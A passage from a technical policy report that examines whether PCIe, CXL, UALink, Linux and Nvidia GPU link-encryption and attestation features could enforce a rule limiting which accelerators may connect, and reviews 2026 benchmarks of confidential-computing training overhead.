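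TSP calls the party that requests data the initiator and the memory device the target. The target tracks which parts of its memory belong to a protected environment, in units as small as 64 bytes. Each read request indicates whether the initiator expects protected or ordinary memory. The reply gives the actual state, so the initiator can detect a mismatch.

Originally, only hosts could be initiators. The CXL Consortium's change notice *Add support for HDM-DB targets with TSP* (2024) extended the role to directly attached accelerators. This is a step towards devices communicating without a CPU in between, but the accelerator's peer here is a memory device. The notice leaves switches and direct peer-to-peer memory traffic outside TSP's scope. It also excludes memory that several initiators use at the same time, which two accelerators could otherwise use to pass messages to each other.

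CXL 3.1 made such connections easier. Das Sharma and Wagh describe how accelerators can reach memory through a switch, bypassing the host, and how separate hosts can communicate through a form of shared memory. An owner barred from connecting two accelerators over a scale-up link could try these routes instead. TSP would not prevent this, because a target that nobody has locked under TSP still handles ordinary requests. According to GVL, TSP can also run with link encryption switched off, so its presence alone does not show that the link is protected.

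### UALink: encryption between accelerators

UALink is an open standard for scale-up links, intended as an alternative to Nvidia's NVLink. Its consortium includes AMD, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Kalyanasundharam (2025), an AMD engineer who co-chairs the consortium's technical task force, describes the first version in *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification*. Switches connect up to 1,024 accelerators into a pod, and accelerators in the same pod can read and write each other's memory.

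UALinkSec encrypts requests, read responses and write responses from one accelerator to another, through a switch that does not need to read the data. This makes it better suited than CXL's encryption to enforcing a rule about permitted peers. It is meant to protect against a physical attacker on the wiring and, on machines with confidential computing, against the infrastructure provider and other tenants in the same pod.

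Kalyanasundharam describes what UALinkSec provides "when enabled", so accelerators can also exchange data without it. Once enabled, it always encrypts, but integrity protection is optional. Synopsys, a consortium member that sells a circuit design for UALinkSec, calls encryption mandatory and authentication optional. The two descriptions agree if encryption is mandatory only when UALinkSec is enabled. "Authentication" here means checking that a message is intact and comes from the right sender, not checking a chip's certificate.

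The optional integrity tags matter for refusing a peer because they let an accelerator detect and discard data from a chip that lacks the key. Without the tags, the accelerator would decrypt that data into noise and might process it as if it were real, although the two chips still could not do useful work together.

On machines with confidential computing, a protected environment under the tenant's control configures UALinkSec. The keys therefore probably come from that environment, although Kalyanasundharam does not describe how the keys reach each accelerator. Synopsys includes key derivation in its design, so an accelerator can compute working keys from a secret it already has, but someone must first supply that secret. If a company owns the pod and is its only user, the company's own software would control the configuration.

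UALink can also keep accelerators apart without encryption. The operator can divide a pod into virtual pods by grouping the ports on each switch, and accelerators in different virtual pods cannot communicate over UALink. This blocks traffic more completely than a TDISP rejection, after which a device can still work elsewhere in the machine.

But virtual pods are groups of switch ports, and grouping ports does not establish which chip is plugged into each one. The operator runs the pod controller, which coordinates the management software that configures the switches, so an owner could change the groups. For virtual pods to restrain the owner, the switches would have to check each accelerator's identity and accept only configurations signed by an outside authority.

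The UALink Consortium released version 2.0 in April 2026, before hardware based on version 1.0 had reached the market, according to Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance* (2026). The summary of additions on the consortium's *Specifications* page lists no change to UALinkSec.

One addition, in-network compute, could complicate encryption between accelerators. It moves some calculations into the network, where a switch might, for instance, add up gradients from many accelerators. With ordinary encryption, the switch would need its own keys to decrypt the values before adding them, and an authority would then have to trust the switches as well as the accelerators.

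### Linux support

Most AI servers run Linux, so these protections also depend on Linux supporting them. *PCI Device Authentication & Encryption* (Poirier, 2025) compares two approaches that Linux developers have been working on.

In the approach called CMA/SPDM, the kernel, the core of Linux, itself authenticates the device. It checks the device's certificate against certificates in a keyring and makes the results available to other software. This approach does not use TDISP. Lukas Wunner's proposed version was still outside the main kernel when Poirier presented the comparison in December 2025.

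The other approach, PCI/TSM, relies on the trusted security manager. The kernel relays messages, while secure firmware such as Intel's TDX module manages the SPDM session and link encryption. Dan Williams's core code for this approach had just been merged for Linux 6.19. It handled the TDISP states but did not yet include device authentication.

CMA/SPDM and PCI/TSM could not run together at that point. CMA/SPDM authenticates a device again whenever it resets, which disrupts the security manager's session. The two mechanisms also reported authentication to other software in different ways. Poirier proposed bringing CMA/SPDM into PCI/TSM so that both would share one authentication process. *PCI device authentication & encryption*, a session abstract by Kardashevskiy and Poirier (2025), suggested building attestation around PCI/TSM first and then reusing what it could for CMA.

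Poirier would place the check between locking the interface and accepting it. A program in the virtual machine would have a third party verify the device, add the resulting certificate to the kernel's keyring and ask the kernel to authenticate the device again. If that succeeded, the kernel would accept the device.

This is close to the permit that a peer rule needs, since a third party's signature would decide whether the device is accepted. However, an owner under restriction could add its own certificate to the keyring or, because Linux is open source, modify the kernel to accept every device.

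In March 2026, Xu submitted code to let Linux set up PCIe link encryption through the TDX module. The target was Linux 7.1, and Xu called the schedule "quite aggressive". The code covered only link encryption, which Intel's platform requires before a confidential virtual machine can accept a device for private memory access.

### Who decides in each case

A company that both owns and uses a cluster would control, or could change, the policy in every row of this table.

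| Mechanism | Who checks whom | Who sets the policy | What a refused peer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDISP | The confidential virtual machine checks the device; the device may check the virtual machine | The virtual machine's tenant | Work as an ordinary device, without access to the tenant's protected memory |
| CXL link encryption | The host authenticates the device; each end then checks the other's integrity tags | Host software, plus any requirement built into the device | Exchange unencrypted data if the host and device allow it |
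| CXL TSP | The host or a directly attached accelerator checks the memory device | The party setting up the protected environment | Serve as ordinary memory |
| UALinkSec | Accelerators check each other's messages if integrity protection is on | The tenant's protected environment, on machines with confidential computing | Exchange unencrypted data if UALinkSec is off |
| UALink virtual pods | Switches separate ports without establishing which chip is attached | The operator, through the pod controller | Communicate within its own virtual pod |
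| Linux CMA/SPDM | The kernel checks the device | Whoever controls the kernel and its keyring | Whatever that party allows |
| Linux PCI/TSM | The security manager runs the session and the virtual machine accepts the device; authentication was still missing in December 2025 | The virtual machine's tenant | Work without access to private memory |

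## Vendor documentation: link protection in shipped GPUs

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already use parts of these standards. Each GPU can open an SPDM session with its driver, the software on the CPU that operates it. By March 2026, at least one cloud company had Blackwell GPUs encrypting the traffic between them over NVLink. However, someone has to switch this protection on, and the GPUs exchange data as usual when it is off. Nvidia's product documents do not explain how two GPUs come to share an NVLink key, so it is unclear from them whether the GPUs check each other.

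### Hopper: encrypted PCIe, open NVLink

When Nvidia first released confidential computing for its Hopper GPUs in 2023, a confidential virtual machine could use only one GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can access. The driver encrypts the data and writes it to the buffer, then the GPU copies it and decrypts it into its own protected memory. The host can read the buffer, but the data in it is encrypted.

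This protects the data crossing PCIe without using IDE, the link encryption in the PCIe standard. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe IDE and TDISP as a faster alternative for Blackwell GPUs, since data would no longer need to be copied through a bounce buffer. This requires a compatible CPU, and any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must let IDE traffic through. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) cites Nvidia's release notes for driver version 590, under which both Hopper and Blackwell still supported only bounce buffers. A permitted-peers rule built on IDE therefore could not have been enforced on Nvidia's GPUs at that point, even though the specification was years old.

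Large models need more than one GPU, so Nvidia offers a mode for Hopper called Protected PCIe. The hypervisor assigns one confidential virtual machine eight GPUs and the four NVSwitches that route NVLink traffic between them. Data between the CPU and the GPUs still goes through encrypted buffers, but data between the GPUs crosses NVLink unencrypted.

NVIDIA's announcement of general availability lists the removal of NVLink encryption among the changes and gives performance as the reason. The mode works on eight-GPU H100 and H200 servers and needs driver 570 or later, firmware 1.7.0 or later and a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines. The August 2025 release notes for driver 580.65.06 (NVIDIA, 2025) limit the mode to air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs and four switches.

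In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attacker could read NVLink traffic. The reply was that an attacker could, but would face practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode it may be hard to find. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach the equipment, which might noticeably slow or corrupt the traffic. The reply described Protected PCIe mode as "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

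Those obstacles have some value for a tenant worried about eavesdroppers, but they do not stop an owner from connecting an extra GPU. The owner does not need to decode the traffic. The GPU at the other end only has to accept ordinary NVLink traffic, and on Hopper this does not require an encryption key that an unapproved GPU would lack.

### Blackwell: from white paper to working driver

Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts and decrypts NVLink traffic at close to full link speed, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs share one confidential virtual machine and encrypt the NVLink traffic between them. Their August 2025 update lists multi-GPU support on Blackwell as current.

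The driver released the same month did not provide link protection between GPUs. In its release notes, NVIDIA allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, so there was no protected peer to connect to, and called the limit temporary. An operations guide from NVIDIA (2025), first issued in November, still listed the one-GPU limit, and the functions that let one GPU reach another's memory returned a "not supported" error.

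In the forum thread, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. The user was told that encrypted NVLink for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, would come in a later release, and later confirmed a working eight-GPU system with driver 590 and "full NVLink encryption". The first dated report is from March 2026, when the cloud company Corvex announced encrypted GPU-to-GPU communication on B200 servers. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026) places Corvex among the first companies to do this in production.

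By July 2026, NVIDIA was presenting NVLink encryption as an established feature. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* lists the feature for up to eight GPUs on B200 and B300 servers and reports a benchmark that used driver 595.71.05. The first dated report of a working system came more than six months after the white paper, so a government that wrote a rule around the white paper in August 2025 would have relied on a feature that customers could not yet turn on.

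The documented protection covers at most eight GPUs in one virtual machine, although Nvidia sells Blackwell racks with 72 GPUs on one NVLink network. Training traffic between servers usually travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet, which NVLink encryption does not cover. The operations guide lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, as unsupported in the protected modes. Protected GPUs in different servers would therefore have to exchange data by a less direct route, and a large training run would involve thousands of GPUs.

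### Keys that stay in use

Key rotation replaces an encryption key periodically, because the more data a system encrypts under one key, the more material an attacker has to work with. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's software rotates keys automatically, but according to the August 2025 release notes, Protected PCIe and Blackwell's single-GPU mode had no key rotation.

NVIDIA warns that an attacker with superuser access could record encrypted traffic under Protected PCIe and try to break the key. To get new keys, the user has to shut down the confidential virtual machine and start it again. The initialization vectors, numbers that must never repeat under one key, can also run out, and in Protected PCIe mode this crashes the application.

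These limits concern the keys for traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Nvidia does not give a rotation schedule for Blackwell's NVLink keys. The schedule would also matter for a rule about permitted peers, because renewing a key is a natural moment to check whether the peer still has permission. If the keys last as long as the virtual machine, an owner could avoid restarting it and keep a connection running after an authority had withdrawn its approval.

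### How a GPU starts and proves its identity

Nvidia documents its confidential computing only in outline. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed more of the design on a server with eight H100 GPUs. They added monitoring code to the parts of Nvidia's driver that have public source code, replaced a cryptography library with their own version to see which keys the closed parts used, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents and talks. They could not look inside the GPU, whose firmware is closed, so some of their account is inference.

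An H100 contains several small processors besides the ones that do the arithmetic. Three of them matter here:

- The **foundation security processor** starts first and checks the firmware that follows.
- The **GPU system processor** manages the GPU and holds the SPDM session with the driver.
- The **secure processor** decrypts and verifies data that arrives from the CPU, and appears to produce attestation reports.

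It is not entirely clear how the two processors divide the work. Nvidia engineers said in one talk that the foundation security processor handles attestation, but in Nvidia's patents the secure processor does. Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia moved the function between generations, and note that both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU anyway.

At startup, code fixed in the foundation security processor checks the signature on that processor's own firmware. On some servers, a separate Microchip controller checks it too. The driver then supplies the GPU system processor's firmware in two pieces. The foundation security processor verifies Nvidia's signature on the first piece and lets it run. The first piece then verifies the second.

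Firmware signing is the most useful feature Nvidia already ships for enforcing a permitted-peers rule. Because an owner cannot run its own firmware on the GPU, a rule in the firmware would be much harder to remove than one in the driver or the hypervisor. The owner can still choose which of Nvidia's signed versions to install, since the firmware is bundled with each driver release. If a new version added a rule, the owner would try to keep the old version. Nertney and Mandakolathur list rollback to older software among the attacks that Nvidia's design defends against, but they do not explain how.

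The GPU's identity comes from a key that Nvidia burns into fuses on the chip during manufacture. Nvidia states in its July 2026 post that this key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host, but does not explain there whether the chip generated the key itself or received it from factory equipment.

The GPU signs attestation reports with an attestation key, not with the fused key itself. It derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. This key changes with the firmware, like the alias keys described earlier, so a list of permitted GPUs would again have to use the device certificate.

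A program in the confidential virtual machine checks the result. It collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver, that link the attestation key to Nvidia's root. It replaces the root it received with its own copy, so a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It then queries an online Nvidia service to check whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the GPU's 64 measurement records with reference values from Nvidia.

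The revocation check resembles a permit that somebody can withdraw. If Nvidia revoked the certificate of a smuggled GPU, every virtual machine that ran the check would reject that GPU. But the check runs in software chosen by the GPU's user, and no other GPU takes part, so a company using smuggled GPUs would skip it.

### Forty-four keys, none for another GPU

After the firmware is running, the driver opens the SPDM session and agrees on a master secret with the GPU system processor. Both sides compute their session keys from that secret. Gu and colleagues list all the keys they found on the H100.

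Most belong to the copy engines, the parts of the GPU that move data in and out of its memory. An H100 offers eight of them for secure transfers. Each has separate keys for the two directions, and each direction has one key for ordinary programs and another for the operating system's kernel, which gives

8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels = 32 keys.

The GPU system processor has six more, for commands, memory transfers and fault reports. The secure processor also has six, for receiving data, checking commands and erasing memory. That makes 44 in total.

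All 44 keys protect traffic between the CPU and one GPU. Gu and colleagues could not have observed a key for traffic between two GPUs. Their H100s ran firmware too old for Protected PCIe, the multi-GPU mode, so they gave each virtual machine a single GPU. A newer Hopper platform would not have revealed such a key either, because Protected PCIe does not encrypt NVLink traffic.

The driver destroys the session keys when it shuts down, and the GPU cannot start a new SPDM session until a reset has wiped its memory. NVIDIA therefore advises administrators to keep the driver loaded between jobs. The key destruction and reset are meant to keep one user's data from the next, but an enforcement scheme could also use them, because an owner could not pass a GPU's identity check with one driver and then hand the live session to another.

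### Who creates the NVLink keys?

Blackwell GPUs need keys to encrypt their NVLink traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain the SPDM session between driver and GPU but not where the NVLink keys come from. The August 2025 release notes and the July 2026 post do not explain where the keys come from either.

In an appendix on future features, Gu and colleagues argue that each pair of GPUs would need its own keys. They say the sending GPU could encrypt data into a small unprotected area of its memory, and the receiving GPU would then copy and decrypt it. They are describing what they think a secure design requires, not Blackwell, whose encryption hardware sits on the link itself. Eight GPUs form 28 pairs, and the 72 GPUs in a rack form 2,556, so Nvidia may have preferred something simpler for larger systems.

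At least three designs would fit what Nvidia has published, and they differ a great deal in what they would offer an authority.

In the first, the driver creates the NVLink keys and sends them to each GPU over the SPDM session it already has. IDE distributes its keys on PCIe in much the same way. The GPUs would then encrypt traffic to each other without having authenticated each other. The driver would decide which GPUs form a group, and it runs in a virtual machine that the owner may control.

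In the second case, the GPUs perform their own handshake over NVLink, each checking the other's certificate against Nvidia's root. That would be mutual authentication in hardware, and an authority would only need to add a way to specify permitted peers, such as a signed list of device certificates that the firmware consults before accepting a key.

The third puts the work in trusted firmware outside the GPUs, for example on the switches. A rule would then depend on whoever writes and signs that firmware, probably Nvidia.

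The source code Nvidia publishes for its kernel driver may contain more evidence. Code that sends NVLink keys to the GPUs would suggest the first design. The absence of such code would prove less, because the closed firmware could be sending the keys instead. Gu and colleagues also cite a February 2025 patent, *Implementing trusted executing environments across multiple processor devices*. They warn that Nvidia's patents describe a broad range of possible designs in abstract terms, so a patent alone would not show which design Blackwell uses.

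### The switches in the middle

NVLink traffic in an eight-GPU server passes through NVSwitches. In Protected PCIe mode, those switches handle unencrypted data, so the tenant has to trust them as much as the GPUs. Nvidia therefore extended attestation to the switches. According to its announcement, the tenant checks the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches and confirms that they are running in Protected PCIe mode.

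This gives the tenant evidence about every chip that can access its data. If someone replaced a switch with a modified one, the tenant's check should detect it. But the switches report to the tenant's software, and Nvidia doesn't describe GPUs checking switches or switches checking GPUs.

On Blackwell, the switches could in principle forward NVLink traffic without reading it, as UALink's switches can. Nvidia does not explain whether they do.

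Nvidia also lets management software separate GPUs without encryption, by dividing an NVLink network into partitions. By default, a GPU must be reset when it moves between partitions, according to Nvidia's driver release notes. The reset guards against one tenant's data reaching the next. Like UALink's virtual pods, partitioning does not restrain an operator who is free to redraw the partitions.

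### Rubin: protection for a whole rack

At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia announced confidential computing across an entire rack for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every bus, including the whole NVLink network, and Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment in an article. This supports the view that Blackwell's limit of eight GPUs is real, because Rubin's rack could not be the first if Blackwell's racks had already offered this.

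A rack-scale mode would matter more for enforcement than an eight-GPU mode because the protected group would contain every GPU that could reach another over the scale-up network (NVLink).

CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* (2026) described the announced rack as forthcoming, with partners due to offer it from the second half of the year. By 21 July NVIDIA was describing Vera Rubin as already at work in Europe's AI infrastructure. NVIDIA's product page lists Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing, but it gives no driver release or date for the rack-scale mode. There is reason to wait for those details, because Blackwell's multi-GPU mode appeared in a white paper while the driver still rejected it. VentureBeat wrote that the benefits depend on whether the attestation claims "hold up in production".

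The product page also describes Confidential Bare Metal, which lets an AI company run its model directly on a dedicated machine, without a virtual machine. The company operates and verifies the environment itself, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary, which helps the company keep its model from the data-centre operator. This would make an outside rule harder to apply through the operator, because the AI company under restriction would also be running the checks.

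| System | GPUs in one protected group | NVLink traffic between them | Evidence of working support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Unencrypted | General availability, with driver 570 or later |
| Blackwell, B200 and B300 servers | Up to 8 | Encrypted | A user's report with driver 590, Corvex's announcement in March 2026, Nvidia's support statement in July 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted, by Nvidia's account | Announced in January 2026; product page names no driver release |

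### Who turns protection on

Someone with control of the server has to select one of these modes, and Nvidia's release notes list an administration program, `gpu_admin.py`, among the components for doing so. Gu and colleagues found that the setting can be stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset. They also assume that an attacker in control of the host can reach the GPU's configuration through the same kind of tool or through the server's remote-management controller.

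Customers who rent GPUs in a data centre may not be able to turn protection on themselves. Spheron delivers its on-demand GPUs with protection off. A customer who wants it has to reserve the hardware, and the data-centre partner then enables the mode during setup.

Gu and colleagues measured how the mode changes a host's access to the GPU's control registers. Their program, acting as a hostile host, tried to read a 16-megabyte block of registers four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned values and most of the rest returned errors. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned errors, and only 1,042 registers (0.02%) still returned values. In this mode, a firewall in the GPU hides most of the registers and blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory.

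With the mode off, the firewall is down, and the host's administrators can freely read and change the GPU's settings and memory. NVLink carries ordinary traffic, and the GPUs train models together as in any unprotected server. A tenant can use attestation to check whether the mode is on, but the GPU keeps working when it is off.

Even with the mode on, the driver rejects all work until somebody sets the GPU to a "ready" state, normally after attestation succeeds. The user also controls this step, because the state can be set either by Nvidia's attestation software or by hand. An owner could therefore skip attestation and declare the GPU ready. Nvidia also provides a developer mode that keeps encryption on but makes performance measurements available. GPUs in that mode start out ready, and they fail attestation, but the failure matters only to someone who runs attestation.

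### The products against the first three conditions

The first condition, that both ends of a link are authenticated, is only half met on the link between the driver and the GPU, and is not shown to be met on any other. The driver can authenticate the GPU, but neither Nvidia's white paper nor the IBM and Ohio State study describes the GPU requesting a certificate from the driver. Hopper's NVLink has no cryptography to authenticate the GPU at the other end. Blackwell's encryption proves that a peer holds the right key, but as authentication this is only as reliable as the check made before the peer received the key, and Nvidia has not documented one. If Blackwell GPUs run a handshake with each other, they would meet this condition whenever the mode is on.

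None of the shipped products meets the second condition, that an unauthenticated link carries no useful traffic. They normally run with NVLink unprotected. Hopper fails the condition even in its protected mode, because the traffic between GPUs never depends on a key.

In the single-GPU mode of 2025, Nvidia's software blocked a Blackwell GPU's connections to other GPUs when protection was switched on and restored them when protection was switched off. A chip built to enforce permitted peers would instead need to keep NVLink closed until the protected mode was running with an approved peer.

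The third condition is that the owner cannot switch the rule off. The products fail this condition by design, because whoever can enable the mode can normally leave it disabled. But Nvidia already has most of what it would need to remove that choice. Its GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and Blackwell has the encryption hardware on the link. In principle, Nvidia could release firmware that ignored the mode setting and always required encrypted NVLink. Owners could still run Hopper GPUs unencrypted at full speed, and Blackwell owners could stay on earlier firmware unless the GPU blocked it.

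## Benchmarks: what protected links cost

In 2026 tests, eight-GPU servers trained 10 to 32 percent slower with confidential computing on. Most of that slowdown probably comes from parts of confidential computing other than the encryption on the links between GPUs. A permitted-peers rule would need protected links but could do without much of the rest, so it might slow training considerably less.

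### Training with protection on and off

*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports tests by Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models for customers inside confidential virtual machines. Tinfoil ran the same workloads with protection on and off on both of Nvidia's recent GPU generations, using one server with eight B300s (Blackwell) and another with eight H200s (Hopper). Turning protection on also encrypted the CPU's memory, so the results cover the whole confidential system, not just the GPU links.

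For their training tests, Verma and Drean fine-tuned existing models, meaning they trained them further on new data. Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. LoRA, a less demanding method, updates only a small set of added weights. Verma and Drean ran each test once per mode and took the median speed, typically over 80 to 100 steps.

Confidential.ai, another company in the field, tested eight B200s, which are also Blackwell GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the time per training step for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. The table converts these times into lost throughput.

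| Tested by | Server | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 18.0% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32.3% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 21.0% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 29.7% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 41B dense model, 16-bit numbers | 11.7% |
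| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 41B dense model, 8-bit numbers | 19.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 43B mixture-of-experts model | 10.0% |

LoRA loses more than full fine-tuning because it does less arithmetic per step, while the overhead around each step stays about the same.

Both companies have a commercial interest in making confidential computing look fast, so Tinfoil's large performance losses are more believable. Differences of a few percentage points are weak evidence when each mode was run only once, because single runs in Asad and Grunseid's inference tests varied by about two percentage points either way.

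None of these tests used more than eight GPUs, while a frontier training run uses many thousands. In protected mode, data going to a GPU in another server has to pass through the CPUs of both servers. According to Asad and Grunseid, this traffic would use the encrypted channel between CPU and GPU, which ran at about 10 gigabytes per second on their server. They did not measure training across servers, where the losses could be much larger.

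### Hopper as a control

Verma and Drean also timed exchanges between GPUs. For messages of up to one megabyte, protection added 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. For large transfers, Blackwell kept 89% of its unprotected NVLink bandwidth and Hopper kept 94%.

Hopper does not encrypt NVLink traffic even in its protected mode, so encryption on the wire cannot be causing its delay. If Blackwell has the same underlying overhead, encryption accounts for one or two of its 10 to 15 microseconds of delay and about 5 of the 11 percentage points of lost bandwidth.

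This comparison is good evidence but not proof. Nvidia could have removed Hopper's overhead in Blackwell and added an encryption delay of similar size, although that would be quite a coincidence. A test of Blackwell with protected mode on and NVLink encryption off would settle the question, but neither company ran one.

Asad and Grunseid instead attribute the added latency to NVLink encryption. On their B200s, the time for a small write from one GPU to another rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The increase of 10.8 microseconds falls within Tinfoil's range for Blackwell. They also attribute the whole loss in training performance to encrypted communication between GPUs. They had no Hopper server to compare with.

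The paper's bandwidth figures raise a further doubt. An all-reduce adds up values from several GPUs and gives every GPU the total. On four B200s, protection cut all-reduce bandwidth from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a drop of 16 percent, though the paper reports 10 percent. At the lower rate, communication takes about 19 percent longer. For this alone to lengthen a training step by 13 percent, as in the 16-bit test, communication would have to take up about 70 percent of the unprotected step. That seems high, although the training test used eight GPUs and communication's share could differ there.

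### Staging buffers, launches and firmware

Bandwidth drops most between the CPU and the GPU, where data passes through the bounce buffer described earlier and the CPU encrypts it in software. On a B300, Verma and Drean measured the usual fast path at 55.7 gigabytes per second without protection and between 4 and 11 gigabytes per second with it.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found the same pattern on both generations. Protected mode cut bandwidth from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second on a B300 and from 55.3 to 10.0 on an H200. Issuing several copies at once normally speeds up transfers, but it did not help in protected mode because the GPU handled a program's protected copies one at a time.

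The CPU also has to wait more often. In protected mode, a request to copy data can block the CPU until the copy finishes. The CPU then can't prepare the next piece of work during the copy, as it can without protection, and the GPU may run out of work. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a single GPU, with no NVLink traffic to encrypt, generated 39 percent fewer tokens with protection on, and its utilization fell from 74 to 57 percent. On a different model, software patches that moved the wait to a separate CPU thread helped bring the loss below 1 percent in most runs.

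Protected mode also slows commands. When the CPU launches a small program, called a kernel, on the GPU, protected mode sends the command through an encrypted channel. Verma and Drean found that the time per launch on a B300 rose from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, a 3.5-fold slowdown, compared with about twofold on Hopper.

Software can reduce this overhead by recording a sequence of launches as a CUDA graph, which the GPU replays after one command. Asad and Grunseid built a synthetic test with about 181 launches per step. Protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the CPU issued the launches separately, but only 1.04 times as long when one graph contained them all.

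Yin and Wang attribute most of the loss in their own B300 inference test to small copies rather than launches. In their profile, 1,138 copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. The papers used different models and software settings, so each explanation could be correct for its own system. Both causes lie between the CPU and the GPU, and neither involves NVLink.

The added delay on exchanges between GPUs seems to come from setup work by the GPU's secure firmware. Verma and Drean found a fixed delay per operation, whatever the message size. Nvidia's firmware is closed, so they inferred the cause from the timings.

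A simple calculation shows how much this fixed cost could matter. Suppose a model has 80 layers split across GPUs, and each layer needs two exchanges on the way forward and two on the way back. That makes 320 exchanges per training step. At 12.5 microseconds each, the added delay is

320 × 12.5 microseconds = 4,000 microseconds = 4 milliseconds.

If the step takes two seconds, 4 milliseconds is 0.2 percent of it. That delay could explain the 21 percent loss in the Llama test only if the unprotected step lasted about 15 milliseconds, which is far too short for a model of that size. Launches could add more time. At 18.6 extra microseconds each, 5,000 launches would add 93 milliseconds, or less if the CPU could issue some of them ahead of time.

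### Nvidia's claim of nearly identical throughput

Verma and Drean quote Nvidia's claim of "nearly identical throughput" in protected mode, which comes from a technical brief that gives no measurements. Nvidia published measurements in its July 2026 post, with a headline figure of 98 percent of normal performance. It ran Qwen3.5-397B, a large mixture-of-experts model, on B300s with 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Protected mode reduced the server's throughput by between 1.0 and 7.5 percent, depending on the combination.

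This is compatible with the slowdowns Tinfoil reported for training, because Nvidia measured inference (running a finished model). Nvidia also used a version of the inference software SGLang patched for protected mode. The patches moved the wait for copies off the main thread, and SGLang also used CUDA graphs to reduce the number of launches. Nvidia's baseline left out an SGLang option that speeds up exchanges between GPUs, so the comparison may understate the slowdown relative to the fastest unprotected setup.

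Verma and Drean's inference results vary much more. With software adapted to protected mode, the delay between tokens rose by as little as 1 percent. With unmodified software running the model Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, it rose by 118 percent for a single short request and by 49 percent for 32 simultaneous requests with long prompts. The larger load gave the GPUs more arithmetic for each launch and exchange.

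Nvidia's inference figures are therefore a poor guide to the performance overhead of a rule aimed at large training runs. Similar patches might improve training software, but Nvidia's post includes no training test.

### Encryption without dedicated hardware

The academic study *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much overhead link encryption would add on a GPU without Blackwell's encryption circuits, such as Hopper. The researchers had no driver that supported confidential training on several GPUs, so they wrote encryption programs that ran on the GPUs' ordinary processing units. They checked this emulation against a real H100 in protected mode on single-GPU training. The results were within 16 percent for image models and differed by an average of 1.3 percent for language models.

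With four GPUs, encryption made a training step take 8.68 times as long on average. The worst case was GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, at 41.6 times. The GPUs shared their results through a ring all-reduce, in which each GPU repeatedly passes a piece of data to its neighbour. With n GPUs, this takes 2(n − 1) rounds, and in each round every GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. If a training step contains k all-reduces, each GPU therefore performs

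4 × k × (n − 1)

cryptographic operations. GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces per step, which gives 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations. When Lee and colleagues combined the data into fewer, larger exchanges, the slowdown fell to 3.03 times.

These figures are weak evidence about Blackwell, but they suggest that adding link encryption to existing Hopper GPUs through a firmware update would carry a high overhead. Circuits designed into a new chip would have a much lower overhead. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an order-of-magnitude estimate for an H100 of about 3 percent of the chip's computing power, energy or board space. It multiplies the NVLink bandwidth of 900 billion bytes per second by 75 operations per byte and divides by the chip's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

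### The bandwidth that tags use

Even with fast encryption circuits, integrity tags use some of the link's bandwidth. Na, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Supporting Secure Multi-GPU Computing with Dynamic and Batched Metadata Management*, using the GPU simulator MGPUSim. They modelled four GPUs based on AMD's R9 Nano, with 50-gigabyte-per-second links and encryption hardware. The simulated GPUs ran general programs, such as matrix multiplication, rather than large-model training.

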